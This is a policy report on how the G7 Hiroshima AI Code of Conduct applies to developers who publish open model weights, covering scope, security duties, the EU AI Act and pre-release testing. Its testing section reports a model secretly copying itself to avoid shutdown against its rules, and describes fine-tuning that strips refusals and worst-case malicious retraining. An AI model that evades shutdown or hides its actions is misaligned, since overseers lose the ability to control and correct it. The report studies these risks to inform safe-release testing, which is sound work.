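# How the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct applies to developers who release open weights

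## What is the Hiroshima code, and what changes when a developer publishes weights?

The Hiroshima code is a voluntary list of eleven actions for organizations that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also participating) published it on 30 October 2023 as the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The actions range from testing a model before launch to protecting personal data in training material.

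Some developers let people use a model only through servers that the developer or a partner runs. Others release it openly, which means they publish its weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. The code does not mention open release, and several of its actions make most sense for a developer who still controls the model.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the code

The code takes its name from the G7 leaders' summit in Hiroshima, which Japan hosted as G7 president in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT was released. The Manila Bulletin's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* (2023) reports that the leaders promised in their final communiqué to hold discussions within the year on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. They also announced a working group on issues from copyright to disinformation.

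Digital ministers took up the work online on 7 September. The G7 (2023) statement from that meeting focuses on generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Two outside bodies took part: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that now works within the OECD.

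In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and the code. They called on developers to commit to the code and told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December. It has four elements: an OECD report on generative AI, the guiding principles, the code, and joint projects on matters such as disinformation (G7, 2023). The ministers also extended the principles from developers to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use and digital literacy. The code still addresses only developers and has no twelfth action.

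The eleven shared headings are worded almost identically, so the two documents differ mainly in detail. Principle 6 in the December document is a single sentence on security. Action 6 of the code adds three paragraphs of detail, including who may have access to model weights. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the principles as general guidance and the code as detailed instructions for developers under the same headings.

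Governments outside the G7 have since given their support. By August 2026, 69 countries and the European Union belonged to the Friends Group, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). Japan launched this voluntary group in May 2024.

### Legal character

The G7 calls the code "voluntary guidance", and the text sets no penalties or deadlines and names no regulator. The G7 intended developers to follow the code's actions while governments work out longer-lasting or more detailed rules. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse it.

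The code is also risk-based, so a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon should do more than one whose model sorts invoices. But the G7 set no numerical threshold for the level of risk or for which models are in scope. The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", which include the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think this looseness likely reflects a wish to keep pace with the technology. It also means that developers of borderline models have to judge for themselves whether the code applies.

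The code's wording is firmer in some places than in others. Organizations "commit" to give attention, as appropriate, to chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks when they design tests. They "should" publish transparency reports. The G7 only encourages them to put copyright safeguards in place. Because the code is voluntary, these differences have no legal force, but they give some idea of where the seven governments could agree on stronger language.

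The code lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way. The European Union's binding AI Act and the guidelines for business that Japanese ministries issued in April 2024 are both compatible with it.

The code still matters to lawyers. Habuka and Socol de la Osa class it as soft law, meaning guidance that has no legal force but can shape conduct. Companies may follow it because they expect regulation later, parties may refer to it in contracts, and it can play a part in decisions on civil liability. A government can also copy its content into a statute, which makes the copied part binding.

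### Has the G7 revised the text?

The G7 has apparently not updated the code in the three years since it was published in October 2023. The G7 described it as a "living document" and promised, in the code itself and again in the October and December statements, to review and update it as necessary.

The evidence for this is only that later records consistently mention no new or revised code. *News & Updates*, a log from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, covers May 2024 to April 2025 and lists new member countries and a new reporting scheme, but no new code. *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from the civil society group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), includes a timeline up to March 2026 and a list of official documents, and the only code it includes is the one from 2023. When the G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, they commended a revised reporting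 framework but did not mention a revised code.

Only the reporting framework, an OECD questionnaire on how organizations follow the code, has changed. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in May and described it as a contribution to monitoring the existing code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is still organized around the code's eleven actions.

No revision or replacement of the code appeared in autumn 2026 either. G7 ministers discussed the security of frontier models, the most capable ones, on 20 October, and 春夏冬 reports that they took the Hiroshima process as a foundation for closer cooperation. On 9 November, six governments and ten companies signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which credits the Hiroshima process with helping lay the groundwork for newer commitments.

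### The eleven actions

| Action | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment, with both internal and independent testing |
| 2 | Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment, and deal with them |
| 3 | Publish what a system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it |
| 4 | Share information on risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia |
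| 5 | Adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy |
| 6 | Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders |
| 7 | Help users recognize AI-generated content, by watermarks or other means, where technically feasible |
| 8 | Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks, and to ways of reducing them |
| 9 | Give priority to systems that address major problems such as climate change, health and education |
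| 10 | Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate |
| 11 | Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Some of these actions have little to do with whether a developer publishes its weights. A company can fund safety research (Action 8) or join a standards committee (Action 10) either way. But Action 2 concerns what happens once people are using the model, and how much of that the developer can see depends almost entirely on how it released the model.

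### Weights, and the degrees of openness

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training starts with numbers that produce nonsense. The developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The finished numbers are called weights. They are stored in one or more files, and the software that runs them is often generic, so anyone with the files and adequate computers has a working model. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch.

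With a hosted model, users send questions to a server, where the model runs, and get back only the answers. With an open-weight model, they can download the model file itself. Some companies offer both. OpenAI, long known for hosted models, announced an open-weight family called GPT-OSS in August 2025. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025, with developers in the United States, China and France in the lead. Their average performance has risen quickly since early 2024, after the G7 had finished writing the code.

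Openness is a matter of degree, because a developer can publish some parts of a model and withhold others. The OECD sorts these parts into code, documentation and data, and counts the weights as data. A developer might publish the code for running a model but not the weights, publish the weights with little documentation, or release them only to people who accept a restrictive licence. Few outsiders could rebuild a model from its weights alone, because they would also need the training data and training code.

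The vocabulary for all this is unsettled. In a document of 29 May 2026 on AI openness, the G7 digital ministers conceded that the meaning of "open-weight" and "open source" AI "remains contested". They had help with the drafting from the Open Source Initiative (2026), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, in a partnership that lasted three months. According to the Initiative's summary, the result sets out these labels:

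- "Weights Available", for a model under a proprietary licence;
- "Open Weights", for a model under an open source licence;
- "Open Source AI", for a model that broadly meets the Initiative's own definition, with a stricter rule on training data: the developer may withhold it only where publication is legally or technically impossible.

The G7's term "Open Weights" is narrower than the ordinary one, which covers any model whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence. The ordinary sense is more useful for the question of control, because a licence determines what people may lawfully do with the file but doesn't affect what they are able to do with it.

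### What the developer gives up

A developer who publishes weights first loses the ability to see how the model is used. Every request to a hosted model passes through a server, where the operator can keep records, look for patterns of abuse and investigate unusual requests. A downloaded model need not send anything back. It may be running on a hospital computer with no internet connection, and the developer will learn of a problem only if someone reports it. Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies that host them, and the OECD therefore distinguishes firms that develop models from firms that provide them. A cloud host can see some of the traffic on its own servers, but it is often not the company that developed the model.

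A developer that publishes weights also loses control over users. The operator of a hosted model can require an account, refuse a customer or suspend one who breaks the rules. After open release, the developer can rely only on its licence, which it can enforce in court if it can identify the offender. Breaking the licence does not stop the model from working.

Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. Others are in the weights, where training has taught the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who downloads a copy can leave the filter off and weaken the refusals by fine-tuning. The OECD says that on release, control over use is "effectively lost" and people can get round the safeguards. Release also makes flaws harder to fix. If a researcher finds a trick that defeats a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can patch that model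 for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and urge people to switch, but copies already downloaded stay as they were. Altered versions also circulate, and the OECD warns that these make risks harder to track.

Last, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. It can shut down a hosted model, but taking down a download page doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded or passed on. A developer that starts with a hosted model can still publish the weights later, but it can't undo publication.

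After releasing weights, a developer can still run its own hosted version with full monitoring, publish documentation and warnings, and correct its mistakes in the next release.

### What others gain

Most of what the developer gives up passes to other people. Outside experts can inspect the model directly for bias or security flaws, without asking permission or worrying that the developer might change the model during a study. The OECD links this access to transparency and accountability.

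Local use matters most to organizations that cannot send their data elsewhere. A hospital or defence ministry can run the model on its own machines, so patient records or secrets never reach an outside company. It also does not depend on a foreign supplier to keep a service running, which is part of why governments link local use to sovereignty.

The third gain is that others can adapt the model. Start-ups, universities and smaller governments can start from a capable model instead of paying to train one, and can fit it to languages and regions that a large developer might never have served. Students learn by examining and retraining such models.

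The same access also helps people who want to cause harm. The OECD lists automated cyberattacks and intimate images made without consent among the misuses, and adds that releasing a model may expose private or copyrighted material it has memorized. A weakness that someone finds in published weights can also be used against other models, including hosted ones. The OECD treats biological and chemical misuse as a possible but uncertain danger because the evidence is limited. It recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools such as search engines.

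## Does the code cover open-weight developers, and does it allow open release?

The code covers open-weight developers on the same terms as other developers, and it probably allows them to release weights openly. The G7 included no exemption or specific rule for open models. But under Action 6, developers should store model weights securely and limit access to them, and under a clause in the introduction, they should not deploy systems that pose "substantial risks". A critic could cite either passage against open release.

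### Which open-weight developers are covered?

The G7 addressed the code to organizations "developing the most advanced AI systems". That description does not depend on how a developer distributes its model or whether it earns money from it. The possible endorsers include academia and civil society, and a university laboratory that trains a model is more likely to publish the weights than to run a commercial service.

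The code's scope is hard to pin down because it depends on the phrase "most advanced", and which models qualify changes over time. A model that was among the best in October 2023 is unremarkable today, yet people can still download and run it. Read literally, the code would stop applying to that model once better ones overtook it, even though the model is as risky as before. The G7 also did not specify whether a small model that leads its size class counts, or only one that competes with the best models of any size. On the narrowest reading, the code covers only the few open-weight developers whose models come close to the leading hosted ones.

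In practice, nobody enforces a strict view of the code's scope. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from 11 of the 19 organizations that had filed reports with the OECD by the end of April 2025. Some of them saw an advantage in the vague term "advanced AI systems", which has left room in the reporting scheme for small language models, AI agents and companies that use open-weight models. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for future participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 25 organizations as of 1 May 2026, including Google, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school.

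Developers may be allowed to report even if the G7 didn't have them in mind when it wrote the code. The OECD also takes reports from organizations that only use AI systems. A small open-weight developer can clearly take part, but it is unclear whether the code was meant for it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they want the G7 to agree on shared definitions. Guessing wrong matters little, though, because the code is risk-based and the developer of a modest model would have little to do to follow it.

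### Does a fine-tuner count as a developer?

The code does not define "developing" and has no category for those who modify a model that someone else built, such as a company that downloads another firm's model, fine-tunes it on medical texts and publishes the new weights.

The text gives some support for counting a company that fine-tunes a model as a developer. In Action 11, the G7 lists fine-tuning among the ways to stop a system from revealing confidential data, so it evidently regarded fine-tuning as part of a developer's work. But a fine-tuner did not choose the original training data or the model's architecture and often can't find out much about them, so it could not fully document the system.

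The OECD's reporting form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, doesn't settle whether the code covers open-weight developers. Respondents choose one or more of three roles, or tick "Other". Model developers "design, build, and train AI models", application developers build models into products or services, and deployers put those to use. A company that fine-tunes a model and sells an app based on it is an application developer. A company that fine-tunes a model and publishes the new weights has trained a model but done little to design it, so it must pick the closest role or tick "Other".

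The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the organization that puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the fine-tuner would have to use more than 10²⁴. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Those who exceed the threshold are generally responsible only for what they changed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists their duties as documentation, a summary of the added training data and a copyright policy. For the riskiest class of models, they take on the full set of duties.

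A threshold based on computing operations is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing. Someone who does that to a powerful model and republishes it stays well below the European threshold. The code has no such threshold, and its risk-based approach gives a more sensible result. That person has made a system with risks that the original developer tried to prevent, and should be responsible for them. A shop that trains the same model on its product catalogue adds almost no risk, so the code requires almost nothing of it. The most workable reading is therefore that downstream developers are responsible for the changes they make, provided the result is still an advanced system, although the G7 has not said so.

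### Does Action 6 rule out publishing weights?

Under the detailed text of Action 6, which covers security, developers should require people to store and work with the weights of advanced systems in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access". The stated purpose is to reduce the risks of "unsanctioned release" and "unauthorized access". Developers should also run a programme to detect insider threats, for example by limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

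This can be read as a duty to prevent theft and leaks. An employee who copies the weights to a personal drive, or a hacker who takes them from a server, may cause a release the developer never approved. A company that decides to publish its weights has sanctioned the release and authorized everyone to have access. On this reading, open release is permitted. The word "unsanctioned" supports this reading, since the G7 would not have needed the word if it had meant to rule out every release.

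The stricter reading starts with the phrase "limited access", since a public download doesn't limit access. The heading applies the duty "across the AI lifecycle", and the G7 counts deployment and use as part of that lifecycle, so a developer can't easily argue that the duty ends at release. The sentence about secure storage also covers the weights of advanced systems in general, though the drafters could have limited it with the word "unreleased", as they did in the next paragraph.

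The phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights" suggests, though not decisively, that the code permits open release. If developers always had to lock up the weights of advanced models, all such weights would be unreleased and the word "unreleased" would be redundant. The G7 evidently knew that some developers release weights, and it did not criticize them for it. But the phrase is only an example in a paragraph about insiders, so it does not strictly limit the sentence on storage. "Release" can also include launching a hosted model, as in Action 3, which says developers should publish reports on "new significant releases" of systems. "Unreleased weights" could then mean the weights of a model that has not launched yet, but that meaning fits Action 6 badly, because the weights of a hosted model still need protection from insiders after the launch.

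The history of the phrase also removes most of the doubt. On 21 July 2023, three months before the G7 published the code, seven American companies made promises to the US government. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" and agreed in the next sentence that weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". So the phrase first appeared next to an explicit acceptance of deliberate release. Meta was one of the seven, and it had published the weights of Llama 2 that same week. Eight more companies accepted the same wording in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

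The US government had consulted all the other G7 countries about the July commitments and wanted them to complement the Hiroshima process. The drafters of the code very probably took the phrase from those commitments, although the main evidence is the matching wording. They left out the commitments' sentence on intended release. If the G7 had meant this omission to forbid what the US government had just accepted, it would surely have said so openly.

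*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the companies' commitments as treating weights as core intellectual property. In Action 6, the G7 similarly asks for insider protections that match those for a company's most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. A company that protects such property from theft is still free to release it.

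Neither text contains a method for deciding when to publish weights. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes the same point about the American commitments. It argues that open source "remains an open question" for the seven companies because nothing in the announcement explains how they should decide on an intentional release.

Later G7 statements also fit the permissive reading. In their May 2026 document on AI openness, the G7 digital ministers credited open-weight models with good value for money, adaptation to particular sectors and "strategic digital autonomy". They added that governments and others should assess openness in light of security vulnerabilities, supply-chain risks and dual-use concerns (the same model can serve peaceful and harmful ends). The document is non-binding and does not mention the Hiroshima code, so it is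 not an official interpretation. But the ministers also drew up labels for different kinds of open release, which they probably would not have done if they thought their own code prohibited them all.

Action 6 therefore leaves an open-weight developer free to publish. Until release, the developer should guard the weights as closely as any other developer, because a leak would take away its choice of whether and when to publish them, perhaps before it has finished testing. Publication ends the duty to limit access only for the published weights, so the developer should keep protecting anything it has not published, such as a larger version of the model, an unfinished successor or the training data.

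### When would a release be unacceptable?

The code comes closest to limiting release in a sentence in the introduction, before the numbered actions. There the G7 states that organizations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that help terrorists, encourage criminal misuse, damage democratic values, do particular harm to individuals or communities, or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It calls these ways of developing or deploying systems "not acceptable", which is some of the strongest language in the document.

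The code doesn't define "deploy", but it would be strange if releasing a model to the public did not count. The phrase "in ways that" matters more, because it makes the method of deployment relevant as well as the system's capabilities. A model might therefore be acceptable when it runs on the developer's server but not when anyone can download it.

Suppose a model could give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and its developer has trained it to refuse. While the model is hosted, the developer's safeguards together may keep the risk low, but few of them would still work after the weights were published. A developer who takes the clause seriously should keep that model on its servers. The clause would not stop the same developer from publishing a model that lacked this ability, whether or not it was trained to refuse.

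Most cases are less clear, because the G7 did not say what makes a risk "substantial" or what to compare it with. If similar models are already available for download, the developer can argue that the marginal risk of one more is small. An opponent can reply that the clause is about the risk a system poses, regardless of what others have already published. The text is compatible with both positions. It is also unclear whether benefits count. Action 1 uses a different standard, "unreasonable risks", which suggests weighing risks against benefits, but "substantial" does not obviously suggest this.

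The developer decides whether a release is acceptable under the code, which creates no body to rule on it. The OECD's later reporting scheme also leaves this judgement to the developer. The original form, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, included a question on how each organization defines or classifies risks "such as unreasonable risks". In version 2.0, the OECD asks at what threshold a severe risk becomes unreasonable and who has the authority to approve deployment. An organization without formal thresholds may describe its decision-making instead.

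According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organization is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess or verify the substance of its answers. Being on the public list therefore does not certify that an organization complies with the code. The OECD may, however, remove an organization that acts contrary to its own submission or supplies inaccurate information. A developer that promised never to publish a model above a certain danger threshold could therefore lose its listing for publishing one, while a developer that never set a threshold could publish the same model and stay listed.

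### How does the EU AI Act treat open models?

Unlike the code, the AI Act has special provisions for open models. Its rules for general-purpose models cover those that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that providers are exempt from some duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, publish its parameters (which include the weights), architecture and usage information, and do not make money from it. Exempt providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and downstream developers, but Article 53 of the Act still requires them to have a copyright policy and publish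 a summary of their training data.

Many models that people call open do not qualify. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer counts as making money from a model if it lets individuals use it free but requires businesses to pay. A developer that collects personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless it does so strictly for security. A model in the G7's "Weights Available" category, with commercial restrictions in its licence, would therefore not qualify, even though anyone can download it.

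The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models whose capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Above it, open-weight developers have the same duties as developers of hosted models, including evaluating and reducing risks, but the Act does not forbid them to publish the weights.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, apparently without changing the exemption. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement power for the EU's AI Office. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments took effect on 27 July and rolled back nothing already in force. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article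 53* reports that the negotiators kept 2 August 2026 as the enforcement date for the transparency and copyright duties in Article 53.

The code and the EU AI Act differ most over mid-sized models. Under the Act, a non-profit that gives away a model below the systemic-risk threshold has less paperwork than a company that sells access to a similar one. The code has no lighter rules for the non-profit, which may even have to do more under the code's risk-based approach if releasing the weights makes misuse easier.

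## What should be tested before weights are published?

Before publishing weights, a developer should test both the version it plans to release and the dangerous versions that other people could make from it. This follows from Action 1, on finding and reducing risks, and the G7's request that developers carry out every action in a manner "commensurate to the risks", although the code does not state it explicitly. Publishing weights increases some risks, so the tests have to cover more.

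### What Action 1 covers

Under Action 1, developers should combine their own tests with independent external ones. The G7 names red-teaming as one method, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. Developers should run the tests in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before launch, and then reduce the risks they find.

Developers should also try to make their work traceable by keeping records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system. These records are especially useful after open release, because the developer can't recall copies of the weights. If someone finds a danger two years later, the developer can still look up which training material was responsible and whether its newer models share the problem.

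The G7 lists the risks that developers should consider when they design tests. Developers should consider whether a model makes it easier for people, including non-state actors, to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They should also consider whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws, though defenders need the same skill, and whether it can copy itself or train other models. The societal harms on the list include discrimination, breaches of privacy and disinformation. The list also includes events that set off chain reactions that could affect a whole city, and dangers to health and safety, such as interference with critical infrastructure.

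Open release makes it easier for a model to copy itself, because its weights are already on a public website. A hosted model would first need access to its own weights, which the developer guards.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 simulated work assignments in which Beam, the company's first open-weight model, had an opportunity to weaken some control over itself. Beam never resisted shutdown in the three scenarios designed to test that. In another scenario, it learned that it would be shut down permanently before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could finish the work, and it did not disclose this. In its written reasoning, it typically acknowledged that such copying was not allowed. Reflection AI points out that the test measures how often a model attempts such things, not whether it would succeed against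 real controls.

### The last checkpoint

For a hosted model, the test before launch is one of a series. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the larger GPT-OSS model, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

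Test results can therefore affect who has the model only if they arrive before publication, which is a good reason to bring in external testers early. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that four organizations examined its Inkling model before release. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research at deception and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, none of them found capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models. The company's account includes no scores, so readers cannot check how close the comparison was.

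A developer can also create more opportunities for testing by widening access in stages. Thinking Machines suggests starting with hosted access for a limited group, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, a developer can also offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets users retrain the model on the company's servers while the company can still monitor use and revoke access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes release tiers that depend on context and demonstrated safety.

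Staging fits Action 1 well because the developer can still act on what it learns at each step. However, a university laboratory may be unable to run a public service. A careful attacker also has good reason to wait for the download, so a hosted phase without incidents is only weak evidence that a download will be safe.

### Why the released version is the wrong thing to test alone

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated harm by measuring how frequently a model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this covers only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

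Casper and colleagues report that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on harmless text also sometimes weakens safeguards unintentionally.

The original developer is responsible for deciding to publish a model's weights, even if whoever alters the model is responsible for the changes, and it can foresee that some people will strip out the refusals. Under Action 1, tests should address risks "whether accidental or intentional", and people who intend harm are the most likely to alter the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise calls for testing, before release, the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model.

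### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before the release of GPT-OSS, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could. They assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build an equivalent from scratch. They first trained a version to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity and, with the help of a web browser, in biology.

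The released and retrained models differed most on a set of long written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. If OpenAI had tested only the released model, it would have learned almost nothing about what the weights contained.

Other results were more reassuring. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI mainly compared it with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Retrained GPT-OSS beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points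 better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The researchers used 264 practice challenges in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The retrained model improved at most slightly on professional-level challenges. In simulated computer networks, neither GPT-OSS nor o3 succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on hacking did not fix. OpenAI says its internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

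The study used small training sets and basic software tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have elicited more capability from GPT-OSS. However, the researchers did not retrain the other open-weight models they compared it with, which makes GPT-OSS look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was. The results also describe a model from August 2025, so they are better evidence for the method than for any conclusion about the models developers are publishing now.

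Few developers have followed the example. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, GPT-OSS, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines has also reported one. It trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models already gave.

### What a 2026 test of an unaltered model can miss

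Reflection AI tested Beam for risks in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and compared it with up to 12 other open-weight models. Its assessment of these four risks describes tests of Beam with its refusals in place, but no tests of a retrained version.

In one test, 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only an AI model. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes only that neither model gives novices material help.

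Even that conclusion is uncertain for a downloadable model. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 and most of the other models refused fewer than 36%. Some Beam users may have done badly in the trial because the model refused their requests. If so, the trial partly measured a safeguard that a real attacker could remove. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models and about twice the reference score for human experts. This suggests that Beam has knowledge a retrained version could use, although a multiple-choice score does not establish that someone could make a weapon.

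Reflection AI did test some ordinary changes that users make. Two compressed versions of Beam, which need less memory, refused 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the original. So compression does not seem to break the refusals, though deliberate retraining is a much harder test.

### How much testing is "commensurate"?

The G7 did not say how large an attack a developer should simulate. Asking a university to spend a million dollars attacking a small language model would make little sense. A sensible first step is to remove the model's refusals and repeat the ordinary tests, which costs far less than training the model did. If the altered version does poorly on questions about weapons and can't carry out long tasks, the developer can reasonably stop there. If it scores near expert level, the developer should go on to specialized training, outside testers and trials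 with people.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for programming, gives an example of such grading. The evaluators used public tests, private tests of skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, and private tests of tasks that correspond directly to making harmful agents. They also distinguished the danger of medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill from that of high-impact biological weapons in the hands of experts. A model that is no use to an expert may still help a beginner, so one test can't measure both dangers.

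Altered versions of a model need protection during testing. OpenAI did not publish its retrained models, and a leak would have spared attackers the work of retraining one themselves. The secure environments in Action 1 therefore matter more for these versions than for the model the developer plans to release.

A developer also has to allow for a model becoming more capable after publication even if its weights stay the same, because the software around it improves and people learn how to get more out of it. Reflection AI says that a stronger harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a series of steps, could materially raise Beam's cybersecurity scores. Repeated attempts can also raise scores, and someone with a downloaded copy can try as often as they like without anyone noticing. On a test of getting past the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA, Beam averaged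 27.9%, but scored 51.6% when the best of three attempts at each task was counted.

There is no agreed way to convert this into a safety margin. Casper and colleagues note that there are no standard procedures for testing altered models, and that trying every attack would take too much computing power. Developers can still avoid publishing a model that barely passes the tests. They can also rerun the tests on an unreleased model when better tools appear, which is another reason to stage releases.

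### Which safeguards survive download?

When a developer decides whether a model is safe to publish, it should count only the safeguards that will still work on someone else's computer. For example, Amazon (2026) commissioned a study of its Nova 2.0 Lite model with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below the company's overall danger threshold for weapons, but it improved the technical parts of participants' plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring, which is reasonable for a model on its own servers but would have had no effect on a downloaded copy.

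The most promising alternative is to stop the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. For some, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small AI classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did, and it did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

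The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after training, usually fail within a few hundred rounds. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing costs would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material may be the harder part. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

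Filtering does little to stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage that contained the answer, it could use the information about as well as an unfiltered one. Adding a second technique, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but none of the researchers' defences held when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. An attacker who already has the right document needs the model less, though a model that explains and combines documents could still save that person a lot of time.

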